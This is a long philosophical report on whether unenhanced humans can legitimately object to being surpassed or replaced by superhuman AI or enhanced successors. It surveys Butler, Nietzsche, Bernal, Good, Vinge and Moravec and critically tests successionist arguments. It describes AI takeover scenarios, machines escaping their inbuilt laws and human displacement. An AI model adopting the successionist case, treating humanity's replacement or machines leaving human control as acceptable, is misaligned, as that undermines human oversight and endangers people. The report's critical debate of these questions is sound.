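# Can Unenhanced Humans Legitimately Object to Being Enhanced, Surpassed or Replaced by Superhuman Intelligence?

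## The question and its terms

Unenhanced humans may one day share the world with beings that far surpass them in general ability. This report calls such beings successors. They might be artificial minds, or people who have undergone radical enhancement, which raises a person's capacities far beyond the range humans have had so far. Writers have disagreed since 1863 about whether unenhanced humans would have any good ground for objecting to successors. Some see humanity as one stage in the growth of intelligence, and in recent years a few of them have welcomed artificial minds as heirs to humanity's place, a view called successionism. Others hold that the people left behind would have serious claims based on moral status, consent, fairness or attachment to their own kind.

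For most of that time, successors seemed far off. But on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

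### Four cases

People arguing about successors tend to conflate very different futures, but an objection to one may not apply to another. It helps to distinguish four cases.

- *Divided Humanity.* Some people undergo radical enhancement. Others do not, because they cannot afford it or do not want it. The enhanced soon hold most of the positions that reward ability.
- *Surpassed.* Artificial minds come to exceed every human in general ability. Humans live on, perhaps in comfort, but the leading work in science and government is no longer theirs.
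- *Childless Succession.* One household after another freely chooses to create successors instead of having children. Nobody kills anyone. The last humans die of old age.
- *Conquest.* Successors kill humans, or take their land, wealth or power by force.

In *Surpassed*, humanity undergoes supersession, which means it loses its leading place to successors. *Childless Succession* involves replacement, which is supersession in which humans also cease to exist. *Conquest* can end in either, since successors might dispossess people but leave them alive. *Divided Humanity* is harder to classify because the people who pull ahead are themselves humans by descent. Someone in that world might object to being left out of enhancement or to being pushed into it.

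### What makes an objection legitimate

A legitimate objection is a complaint that has a sound moral ground and that others must answer, even if something else can outweigh it. Suppose a village cinema closes and the owner keeps back the projectionist's last month of wages. The projectionist has a legitimate objection, and the owner owes the projectionist an answer. The regular customers may be sorry that the cinema closed, but that alone doesn't give them a legitimate objection. Many things people feel about successors, such as distaste, nostalgia or wounded pride, could be entirely sincere and still be more like the customers' sorrow.

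The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed one influential account of where the line falls. He called it contractualism, a name he half regrets in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon 2025) because nobody actually makes a contract. Its basic idea is that people should be able to justify their actions to one another. An act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would rule it out. Each person rejects principles on their own behalf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, many people with small complaints therefore cannot add them together to defeat one person's large complaint.

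The complaint need not be about lost well-being. The encyclopedia's example is a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. Suppose a rule lets only members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass. A person could object to that rule while preferring that no one walk there, so envy does not explain the objection. The person resents the use of race as a reason for granting the privilege. In *Divided Humanity*, the same test would distinguish someone who merely wishes for an enhanced neighbour's talents from someone whom the local school or court treats as a lesser sort of being.

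Scanlon also gives weight to security. People want others not to harm them and want justified confidence that others will not, so they care about the principles other people accept as well as about particular acts. In *Surpassed*, humans may suffer no injury and yet depend, for everything they have, on the continued goodwill of beings they could not resist. On Scanlon's account, worry about such dependence can be a reason to reject a principle before anyone has been harmed.

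The account's implications for *Childless Succession* are less clear. A person may think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss without being able to name anyone it would wrong. Contractualism counts only the reasons individuals have on their own behalf, so the badness of a world without humans is not by itself a complaint. But Scanlon accepts that what people owe to each other is only part of morality, so the loss might matter morally in some other way.

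Scanlon and the philosopher Gerald Gaus disagree about whose reasons must count, which matters when the parties are very unequal. Gaus held that a principle is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no principle at all. Scanlon replies that a single person who cares nothing for some group could then block any duty to help it. He wants each party's reasons to be weighed against everyone else's. Applied to successors, Gaus's test would let a successor that is indifferent to humans veto duties to aid them, while Scanlon's would not. Scanlon's test would also require humans to take successors' reasons into account if successors are the kind of being to whom one owes justification.

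### Ground and weight

A complaint can have a sound ground without it following that the complaint should be decisive. Joel Feinberg devised the standard example, which appears in Spafford's *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (2025). A hiker caught in a blizzard will die without shelter, so she breaks a window to get into an empty cabin, and survives. Almost everyone agrees that she acts permissibly. On one influential reading, the owner had a claim against her entry, but the importance of her survival overrode it. The usual evidence is that she now owes the owner for the window. Specificationists, by contrast, say that the owner's right never extended to people who would otherwise die, so there was no claim to override.

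This report follows the first reading, on which the owner has a legitimate objection even though the hiker may go in. The evidence from the window is contested. Spafford imagines that a computer glitch sends someone an email, apparently from a colleague, giving permission for an act that then causes the colleague a large loss. The recipient wrongs the colleague but is not to blame, and it seems unfair to make the recipient bear the whole loss. Spafford concludes that infringing a claim does not in general create a special duty to compensate. If that is right, humans whose objection to successors was sound but outweighed could not assume that anyone owed them compensation. They might still be owed something less definite, such as an acknowledgement that they had lost something they had a claim to.

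*Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes one conception with this structure, in which a right is an important consideration in a moral debate and often, but not always, settles it. Scanlon's phrase "reasonably reject" refers to a later stage, when burdens are compared. If a principle burdens one person, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, a reasonable person withdraws the objection. A legitimate objection in the present sense can therefore have a sound ground without being enough for a reasonable rejection.

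Weighing can also involve more than comparing one person's loss with another's gain. Scanlon's example is a promise that someone could break to help a third party. A principle allowing no exceptions would be too harsh on people in desperate need. But if promises lapsed whenever a third party stood to gain slightly more than the promisee would lose, nobody could rely on a promise, so the value of being able to rely on them must be counted too. Similarly, a principle that let successors take human property whenever they could make better use of it would deprive everyone of security, and that loss would have to be counted along with the owner's.

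Some losses seem to give the loser no ground for objection. John Stuart Mill noted in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a competitive examination benefits from the others' disappointment. He thought society rightly gives the losers no legal or moral right to be spared it, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. People who see no injustice in *Divided Humanity* or *Surpassed* can compare both to examinations that unenhanced humans lose. The comparison is imperfect, because a failed candidate can usually try another career, but in *Surpassed* there may be no field left in which a human could come first.

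### Making successors and what successors do

Mill's discussion of poisons helps with a different confusion. Selling poison and poisoning someone are separate acts, usually committed by different people. Mill wrote that if people only ever used poisons for murder, it would be right to ban their manufacture. Because poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, he preferred precautions: a warning label, and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose.

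A complaint against creating successors is like a complaint against the seller. Humans address it to other humans, and they can make it before anything has gone wrong. Its strength depends on what the makers could foresee, what good the successors might do and what precautions were available. A complaint about how successors behave is addressed to the successors and depends on what they actually do. Either complaint can be justified without the other. If a reckless company produced successors who turned out to be gentle, people could still object to the risk it took with their lives. In *Conquest*, the makers might have taken every known precaution, and the conquerors would still be doing wrong if they are capable of wrongdoing.

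The analogy with poison is limited by that last condition because a successor, unlike poison, may be able to make decisions and act on reasons. If so, some of the responsibility may shift from its makers to it. It may also have claims of its own once it exists, and humans who were entitled to prevent its creation might not be entitled to destroy it afterwards.

### Status, persons, consent and fairness

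The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Kicking a stray dog, unlike clipping a fingernail, needs a justification because the dog itself matters, whether or not it has an owner. Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees and that ordinary adult humans have full moral status. This brings a very strong presumption against killing them or experimenting on them, even to save several others, though extreme circumstances can override it, for instance when a very large number of lives is at stake. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid such beings and to treat them fairly. The term "full" suggests a ceiling, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* leaves open whether a higher status is possible,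 a question philosophers actively debated between 2009 and 2013.

A person, in the philosophical sense, is a being with the capacities that people usually think give full moral status. The most common candidate is practical reasoning, the ability to set ends and act on reasons. Someone uses it when weighing the salary of a job in another city against staying near a sick father. On a threshold view, all beings with this ability have the same moral status, however well they use it. A person need not be human; an intelligent alien or an artificial mind could be one. Newborn babies do not yet have the ability, but most people give them full moral status too, and the encyclopedia's survey of existing theories finds none that fully accounts for this.

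Moral status is also separate from special ties. A parent has two reasons not to kill his child. One is the child's moral status, which applies to every agent, including an intelligent Martian. The other is the relationship between parent and child, which applies only to the parent. An appeal to humans' moral status therefore applies directly to successors, while an appeal to what humans mean to one another may give reasons only to humans.

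Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* quotes the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's example of a host whose consent turns trespassers into dinner guests. Medicine has developed stricter conditions, which require the patient to understand the relevant facts, choose voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also discusses refusal, using the case of a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors may not force the transfusion on the patient, even to save the patient's life. The entry also considers future patients who refuse a treatment that reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. An unenhanced person who refuses enhancement could be in the same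 position.

But people do not have a veto over everything that affects them. A patient who needs a kidney cannot veto other patients' places ahead of them on the waiting list, however much depends on it. So consent applies readily to changes to a person's own body, but it is more debatable whether it applies to changes in the world around them.

In John Broome's theory, fairness means treating equal claims equally. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of siblings who want incompatible outings. If the parents cancel the outing, they are perfectly fair, though neither child gets anything. Drawing lots is less fair because only one child gets the outing they want, but it gives both an equal chance. Picking one child's favourite without a draw is less fair still. But other considerations can outweigh fairness. A doctor who can treat either one patient or two others should not leave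 all three untreated for the sake of fairness.

In this theory, a claim is something others owe to a person, and a need does not always create one. Someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim to most of their neighbours' onions. Anyone who calls *Divided Humanity* unfair in this sense therefore has to show what the unenhanced have a claim to. If they have a claim to enhancement itself, a world in which nobody was enhanced would fully satisfy fairness. Fairness would require something else if the claim were to a decent livelihood or an equal vote.

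The main objections to successors rest on five grounds. The first is harm, since successors, or the process of creating them, could leave unenhanced humans worse off or put them in serious danger. The second is status, the claim that humans keep the protections due to persons however far other beings surpass them. The third is fairness in who gets the benefits of the change and who bears its burdens. The fourth is attachment to humanity, a form of partiality, which is the extra weight people give to those with whom they have a special relation. Critics often call this partiality speciesism when the relation is merely membership of the same species. The fifth is consent, the claim that nobody may impose so great a change on people without their agreement.

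*Childless Succession* is the hardest case to fit under these headings. Nobody suffers violence, and the people without children chose not to have any. Someone who wanted humanity to continue would still grieve, but it is an open question whether their attachment to humanity gives them grounds for complaint.

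## 1863 to 1929: humanity as a stage in evolution

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave readers reason to think that humans had descended from other animals, and some soon began to wonder what might come after humans. Three works from the next seventy years shaped later thinking about that question: a newspaper letter by Samuel Butler, a philosophical narrative by Friedrich Nietzsche and a short book of forecasts by the physicist J. D. Bernal. They supply most of the material for the argument that humans cannot legitimately resist successors because humans themselves succeeded earlier species.

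### Butler's war on the machines

Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand when the *Press* of Christchurch printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, younger than the vegetable and animal kingdoms, with the lever as its earliest ancestor. He argues that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Butler says people often debated which creature would succeed man in ruling the earth, and he answers that humans are building it themselves. Every day they add to the machines' power to regulate themselves, which he says will one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

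Butler expects life under the machines to be pleasant. They will surpass humans in self-control as well as power, and will feel no jealousy or greed. Humans will be to them what horses and dogs are to humans. Much later, philosophers used the same comparison when they asked whether successors could have higher moral status. The machines will have reason to be kind, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler adds that meat-eating has, on the whole, made farm animals happier, which suggests that his reassurances are not entirely serious. Near the end of the letter, he calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He says that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

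The turn is abrupt because he has just described *Surpassed* at its most comfortable, so ordinary harm can't be what justifies the war. Butler calls the trouble "servitude" and "bondage", so he seems to be objecting to dependence. On Scanlon's account, a person can raise that complaint before any injury has occurred. The machines' equally heavy dependence on people might seem to answer the complaint, but Butler notes that it will last only until machines can reproduce by themselves, and after that humans would have nothing to bargain with.

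Butler reworked the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country that has destroyed its machines. In the chapter *The Machines*, the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the country to destroy them. The treatise first presents the views of people who would let the machines take over. They say that the change will be too gradual to shock anyone, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply. They think it foolish to refuse a benefit merely because somebody else gains more from it.

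The author answers that he feels as much horror at the thought that something might surpass his race as at the thought that his remotest ancestors were not human. He would lose all self-respect if he believed that about his ancestors. Darwin had published *The Descent of Man* the year before, so many of Butler's readers had just learned that their remote ancestors were not human. The comparison weakens the author's objection, because presumably most of those readers went on respecting themselves.

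*Erewhon* contains one serious reply to the treatise, by a writer who regards machines as detachable limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, machines are how humans now develop, not their successors. But these limbs cost money, so the view avoids *Surpassed* but leads to *Divided Humanity*. The writer classifies people by horsepower and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs, while the poor wait days or weeks for news that bankers get in a second.

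### Nietzsche's overman

In Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, the first part of which dates from 1883, the hermit Zarathustra comes down from his mountain after ten years and speaks to a market-place crowd that has gathered to see a tightrope walker. He tells them about the overman (*Übermensch* in German, "Superman" in older translations). He says that all beings so far have created something beyond themselves, and asks what his listeners have done to surpass man. Humans will be to the overman what apes are to humans, he says, a laughing-stock or a thing of shame. He calls man a rope stretched over an abyss between the animal and the overman, and says man's greatness is that he is "a bridge and not a goal". The crowd thinks Zarathustra is introducing the tightrope walker, and laughs.

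Zarathustra comes closer than Butler to telling people that they ought not to stand in the way. He reproaches them for preferring to go back to the beast. But the people he praises are volunteers, who work and invent to prepare a house for the overman and go under for its sake. Their consent does not justify sacrificing the rest of the crowd, just as one man's decision to donate a kidney does not permit a surgeon to take one from his brother.

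In *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, Manuel Knoll argues against the many readers who have taken the overman to be a new species. Zarathustra is a fictional character, so scholars now compare what he says with the works in which Nietzsche speaks as himself. In those works, Nietzsche hopes to elevate humanity mainly through education, breeding and leisure. Knoll agrees on this point with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks Nietzsche had in mind personal growth and cultural refinement in a few exceptional people, not technological transformation.

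Nietzsche also protested that "learned cattle" had suspected him of Darwinism on account of the overman, a complaint Gregory Moore quotes in *Nietzsche, Biology and Metaphor*. Dirk Johnson, in *Zarathustra's Overman, or the Suggestive Power of Metaphor*, examines a passage that uses the word to contrast ordinary people with exceptional ones who seem higher in hindsight. If some overmen have already lived, the word can hardly name a species still to come. Babette Babich, in *Nietzsche and/or/versus Darwin*, traces the term to the ancient writer Lucian and reads Nietzsche's use of it as satire.

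The matter isn't settled. Stefan Sorgner, the philosopher whom Knoll is answering, finds striking similarities between the overman and the posthuman, a new species that would follow humans. Zarathustra's talk of worms and apes does suggest that reading, and Knoll himself asks whether Nietzsche sometimes toyed with the idea of a higher species. On either reading, people who cite the prologue in favour of successors should bear in mind that Nietzsche thought humans differ fundamentally in value and called equal rights a poisonous doctrine. Anyone who thinks that all humans have full moral status already rejects much of what he relied on.

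### Bernal's human zoo

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal clearly meant a physical change, and he described the surgery. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and wrote that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that consume nine-tenths of the energy in his food. In his forecast, people first live an ordinary life for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, which they can spend on dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder and connect its nerves to new sense organs and machines. Brains link into compound minds that outlive their members, and synthetic parts eventually replace the last living tissue.

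Bernal doubted that everyone would take part. He observed that evolution rarely transforms a whole way of life, since "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". Past aristocracies had fallen, or their advantages had spread, because aristocrats differed only superficially from everyone else. Altered bodies would create a more lasting barrier. He imagined scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, going ahead while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty and did not interfere. If the majority ever realised that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late for them to act. Such a split was hindered by scientists' solidarity with the rest of humanity and by science's need for recruits from every part of society, but Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken. He gave his general scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of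 happening.

Bernal considered two outcomes for the people left behind. If the world had no room for both kinds, the altered humans would have to reduce the others' numbers in self-defence until they were no longer a serious inconvenience, which is *Conquest* described in administrative language. In the gentler outcome, which he thought should please both sides, the altered humans would move into space and leave the earth as a human zoo, run so intelligently that its inhabitants did not know they were there for observation and experiment.

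The inhabitants might disagree if they found out. They would be comfortable, but they would be research subjects who had never consented and were deliberately kept from knowing there was anything to refuse. Bernal also expected the rulers to use psychology to keep the masses docile but apparently free. People have a sound objection to this on grounds of consent, however much the altered learn from their experiments. But Bernal foresaw that some people might simply leave for space in strange bodies, and those who stayed behind would need a different objection to that.

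Bernal had little patience with such complaints. He predicted that "very sane reactionaries" in every age would tell people to stay in their natural state, by which they would usually mean the previous stage of their own culture. People's desires change as they develop, and an educated Athenian might not have thought modern civilisation a worthy result of his efforts. This is a fair reply to nostalgia, but surgery could also give people worse desires than they started with, and having those desires would not justify them.

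### The stage argument

None of the three wrote out the argument that their works suggest, though Zarathustra comes close. In full it runs as follows.

1. Humans arose by surpassing earlier forms of life.
2. It was good that they did.
3. It would be good in the same way if successors surpassed humans.
4. Therefore, humans may not resist successors.

Richard Sutton, Guillaume Verdon and Daniel Faggella use modern versions of this argument to support handing the future to AI. The argument deserves a careful test because each step sounds harmless to someone who has accepted the one before.

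The first premise is true if it means only that humans descended from apes that lived millions of years ago. But evolution is more like a branching tree than the ladder that the word "surpassing" suggests, with each species a rung above the last and an empty rung above humanity. Chimpanzees are humanity's cousins, and their line has been evolving for as long as the human one. The fish that stayed in Bernal's sea did not fail to become something else. They are better suited than humans to living in water, though humans are better at reasoning.

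The tree has no goal either, so evolution has no predetermined next stage. T. H. Huxley, the biologist who was Darwin's leading public defender, made this point in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, plants might become more and more stunted until only lichens and microscopic organisms survived, and these would then be the "fittest". The philosopher G. E. Moore generalised the point in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that the development that led to humans was temporary and depended on the conditions at the time. Under other conditions, he thought, the same laws of nature would have led to development in reverse, or to human extinction.

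Artificial successors would be a stage of natural evolution only by analogy. In the *Prolegomena* he added to his lecture in 1894, Huxley contrasted wild vegetation with a garden, where the gardener chooses which plants to keep according to an ideal of usefulness or beauty. People can ask a gardener to defend that ideal, and they can ask the same of anyone who builds successors. Calling the successors the next stage of evolution would hardly be a defence.

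### Whether later means better

Most people would accept the second premise, that it was good that humans arose, but their reasons matter. Herbert Spencer, probably the best-known writer on evolution and ethics at the time, constantly used "more evolved" to mean "higher". According to Moore, Spencer argued at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claimed to have shown that they are ethically better, without arguing that being more evolved makes conduct better. Moore granted that Spencer elsewhere held that more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. But that theory requires a separate defence of the idea that pleasure is what makes things good.

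Moore thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, because it means only the survival of those fittest to survive. Some of his contemporaries supposed that "higher" races tended to outlast "lower" ones, such as Native Americans. "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," Moore wrote. In *Conquest*, successors could say the same about humans, but that would not be evidence that they were better.

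The premise is safer if it doesn't rest on who came later. Moore saw no fallacy in believing that evolution has been progress on the whole, but he insisted that this is an ethical judgement and that it doesn't make every difference between the more and less evolved an improvement. To reach that judgement, someone would have to look at what humans have that earlier animals lacked, including music and slave ships, and decide what those things are worth.

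Once the second premise rests on particular goods, the third needs evidence that successors would have those goods or something equally valuable, and great ability alone is not enough. Butler's machines live in perpetual calm, without wants or regrets. He called them glorious, but a reader could just as easily find them empty. Bernal did not know whether the people of the future would be emotional or rational, and admitted that the psychology of a fully mechanised organism must remain a mystery. Without knowing what a being's life would be like, no one can promise that it would be good in the way human lives are.

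The treatise in *Erewhon* replies that if an early plant had been able to reflect on the first animals, it would have thought itself very clever for guessing that they might one day become real vegetables. Humans who ask whether machines will ever have real friendships or write real music may be making the same mistake. The analogy is a good reason not to demand that successors resemble humans, but a poor reason to welcome them, because a plant that cannot tell what is valuable about animals has no grounds for confidence that anything about them is valuable.

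The arrival of successors could also destroy something that the arrival of humans did not, even if it added just as much. Humans have plans for their great-grandchildren and a history that they hope others will continue. As far as anyone knows, no animal alive when humans appeared had either.

### From a good outcome to a duty

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a change can be good without everyone having a duty to let it happen. The argument needs a further premise, such as that people ought to go where evolution is going, which Huxley and Moore both rejected. Huxley argued that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does, since evolution produced immoral feelings along with moral ones. He added that the strongest tend to tread down the weak in the struggle for existence, while morality requires people to help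 their competitors and to make as many as possible fit to survive. He concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the natural process. Moore called it fallacious to hold that people should move in the direction of evolution just because it is the direction of evolution.

Huxley's contrast drew criticism within months. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that humanity might lose a fight against the cosmos. John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, pointed out that Huxley himself had described the ethical process as part of the cosmic one, just as a governor is part of a steam engine. Neither criticism makes the stage argument sound. If everything people do belongs to evolution, so does resisting successors. Hopeless odds may be a reason not to resist, but robbers who outnumber their victim still wrong him. Butler thought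 the supremacy of the machines was only a question of time, but he still called for war against them.

Huxley's point also counts against some objectors. Loyalty to one's own kind and fear of rivals may well have evolved, but so did the thief's greed. The "well-wisher of his species" whom Butler calls on to smash machines therefore needs a better reason than instinct.

Another way to fill the gap is to claim, without appealing to nature, that nobody may block a sufficiently great benefit. A thought experiment in Huxley's *Prolegomena* is a good test of this idea. Huxley imagines an administrator, as far above humans as humans are above their cattle, who takes charge of a colony in order to perfect it. The administrator clears out the native inhabitants and makes the colonists safe and comfortable. When the colonists become too numerous for the land, he gets rid of the incurably ill, the frail,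 the deformed and the surplus infants, as a gardener pulls up defective plants.

Huxley had two main objections to real schemes of this kind. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could pick out, from a hundred children under fourteen, those who would become useful citizens. He also thought that people who grew used to such a policy would lose the sympathy that holds society together. A superhuman administrator might escape both objections, because he could judge the children accurately and need not belong to their society. But each child he put away would still have a complaint. The administrator might argue that the colony's future splendour overrides that complaint, as the hiker's survival overrides the cabin owner's claim, but the splendour would not show that the child had no complaint.

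So the premises support only a weaker conclusion. If successors would have good lives, that is a reason to create them, and people who object have to take it into account.

### Would ancestral apes have been entitled to stop humanity?

Someone who rejects the numbered argument may still find a comparison with our ape ancestors persuasive. Few people think those apes should have prevented humanity from emerging, even if they had foreseen it and been able to stop it. But if they were not entitled to stop humans, why would humans be entitled to stop their successors?

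The apes from which humans descended had little to object to. Each generation closely resembled its parents and did not drive them out, and no ape's life was worse because its remote descendants were more intelligent. The apes alive today are in a different position, because humans have cut down forests those apes need. But that harm comes from the deforestation, and humans would have been just as intelligent without it.

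The apes' fate resulted from natural selection, which is not an agent, so an ape would have had no one to complain to. In Butler's letter, by contrast, "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People who build successors can take precautions or stop, and others can ask them to justify carrying on. If the apes had no complaint only because nobody was responsible for what happened, we can infer little from their case about whether humans have a complaint when they know who is building their successors.

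The imaginary apes also differ from real ones in that they can foresee humanity and deliberate about preventing it. They therefore have practical reason, which on the usual view makes them persons. Suppose they learn that some of their neighbours plan to breed a cleverer line, which will need the whole valley. They have a sound objection to losing the valley, and most people would think them entitled to defend it. Now suppose the cleverer line will settle on an empty island and never have reason to return. The objectors must then say what they would lose. If it is only the distinction of being the cleverest, they resemble Mill's disappointed examination candidates. They would be free to refuse to take part in the breeding, but they would need a further reason to stop everyone else.

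The comparison is persuasive largely because humans are glad to exist, but a good result for one party doesn't show that another had no complaint. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp after soldiers drove them from their villages would not exist without the expulsion. She can be glad to be alive and still think her grandparents had every right to resist. Gladness is also a biased test, because any species that came to dominate the earth would probably approve of the history that produced it. Intelligent octopuses that had exterminated the apes could use the same comparison to argue that no ape should have resisted them.

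The comparison defeats the objection in the *Erewhon* treatise, whose author felt that non-human descendants would disgrace him just as non-human ancestors would. Anyone who accepts having non-human ancestors cannot use that reason against non-human descendants. But apes became humans through their own offspring, and Bernal's altered people would also start life as human children. Butler's steam engines would not, so the comparison fits them less well, unless making something counts as being its parent.

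## 1957 to 1999: intelligent machines as humanity's children

Butler had imagined machines as humanity's successors when no machine came close to thinking. After the Second World War, engineers built electronic computers, and some of the people who worked with them began to forecast machines more intelligent than any human. This changed the case for accepting successors, because a thinking machine, unlike a later species that evolved, would have makers. By the 1980s some of them were calling such machines their children.

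### From directing evolution to building minds

The biologist Julian Huxley, in *Transhumanism* (1957), still expected humans to surpass themselves. Julian wanted people to direct evolution, whereas his grandfather T. H. Huxley had wanted them to combat it. He compared man to someone suddenly made managing director of the business of evolution, without being asked and without being able to refuse. Most of his proposed methods were mild, such as better education, more beautiful towns and techniques for spiritual development. He thought they could lead to an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human known from fossils.

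Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he wanted the species to do this as a whole, not one individual at a time. If everyone advanced together, nobody would be left behind to object. But he did not discuss what to do about people who declined. This omission matters because he was a long-standing supporter of eugenics, and the essay also calls for a population policy aimed at "quality of people".

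The British statistician I. J. Good broke German codes with the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1951, Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave an argument for why humans would quickly fall behind.

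1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
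5. Therefore, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is plausible, because if humans managed to design the first machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth also requires that improvements don't become difficult too quickly. If each one took ten times as much work as the last, the explosion might stop. Good was optimistic about the cost, guessing in a 1962 chapter that once someone had built a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, a small percentage increase in cost would produce a baby Newton. But *Surpassed* doesn't depend on an explosion, since machines could also surpass humans through slow improvement.

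The argument does not imply that the outcome would be good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought it could be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving humans. His 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that in a short autobiography written in 1998 for an award ceremony, Good suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good also thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

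That word affects how much weight an objection carries. If humanity needs the machine to survive nuclear war, people who block it are endangering everyone, and the need to survive might outweigh even a sound objection, but if the machine is itself the main danger, that need strengthens the objection.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought bans were futile, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

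If Vinge was right about competition, a government has a reason not to rely on a ban. But the people the competitors endanger still have a complaint, and it may even be stronger if every competitor would prefer that all of them stop. Vinge also wrote that people are free to establish initial conditions, as when something small sets off an avalanche. So even people who could not prevent successors could object to how others made them.

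### The inheritance argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered intelligent machines humanity's children. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, distinguishes biological heredity, which passes through DNA, from cultural heredity, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he predicts that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that human culture will then continue without human bodies. He describes a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he doesn't mean this as a warning.

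Charles Platt (1995), who interviewed Moravec for *Superhumanism*, objected that this would mean humanity's demise. Moravec replied that robots would no more cause human extinction than a new generation of children makes the adults before it extinct. Marvin Minsky (1994), who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* and answered the title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children."

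Their reasoning can be put in three steps.

1. Parents are right to accept that their children will surpass and outlive them.
2. Intelligent machines would be humanity's children.
3. Therefore, humanity should accept that intelligent machines will surpass and outlive it.

The stage argument depends on where evolution is heading, whereas this one appeals to family feeling. Its answer to people who object out of attachment to their own kind is that the machines are their own kind. Minsky saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, John Horgan (2026) recalls a 1993 conversation in which Minsky predicted that machines would surpass humans as scientists. When Horgan said that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist.

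The first premise is attractive because it fits familiar cases. A father who taught his daughter the violin would be petty to resent her for playing better than he does. If machines were humanity's children, objecting to them out of wounded pride would be just as petty. But most objections to successors aren't about pride, and machines would have to resemble children in several other ways for the comparison to answer those objections.

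### How far machines resemble children

Adoption shows that a child need not share its parents' genes. But coming from human culture doesn't make something a child, since nuclear weapons come from it too. The publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) quotes a fuller claim, that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. Most of the comparison's appeal depends on the shared goals and values, which Moravec's own forecasts make doubtful.

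*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) imagines fully automated companies with laws built into their software. Some set up research divisions in space. When a parent company fails, its division has to survive alone, and it gradually redesigns itself without direction from human voters. Its inbuilt laws matter less and less, and neighbours are likely to eat any entity that fails to keep up. Moravec expected decency to survive because trustworthy entities would find it easier to make deals. That gives the machines a reason to be decent to those who have something to trade, but humans might have nothing the machines want.

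A defender could reply that parents don't stop loving a son who rejects their religion. That is true, but the son already exists. A couple deciding whether to have a child may decide against it, however much they would have loved the child. So parents' acceptance of the children they have doesn't show that anyone should create machines that don't exist yet. Someone might argue instead that humans have a duty to make way for better-off beings, a view philosophers examined in the 2010s, but that argument would not need the comparison with children.

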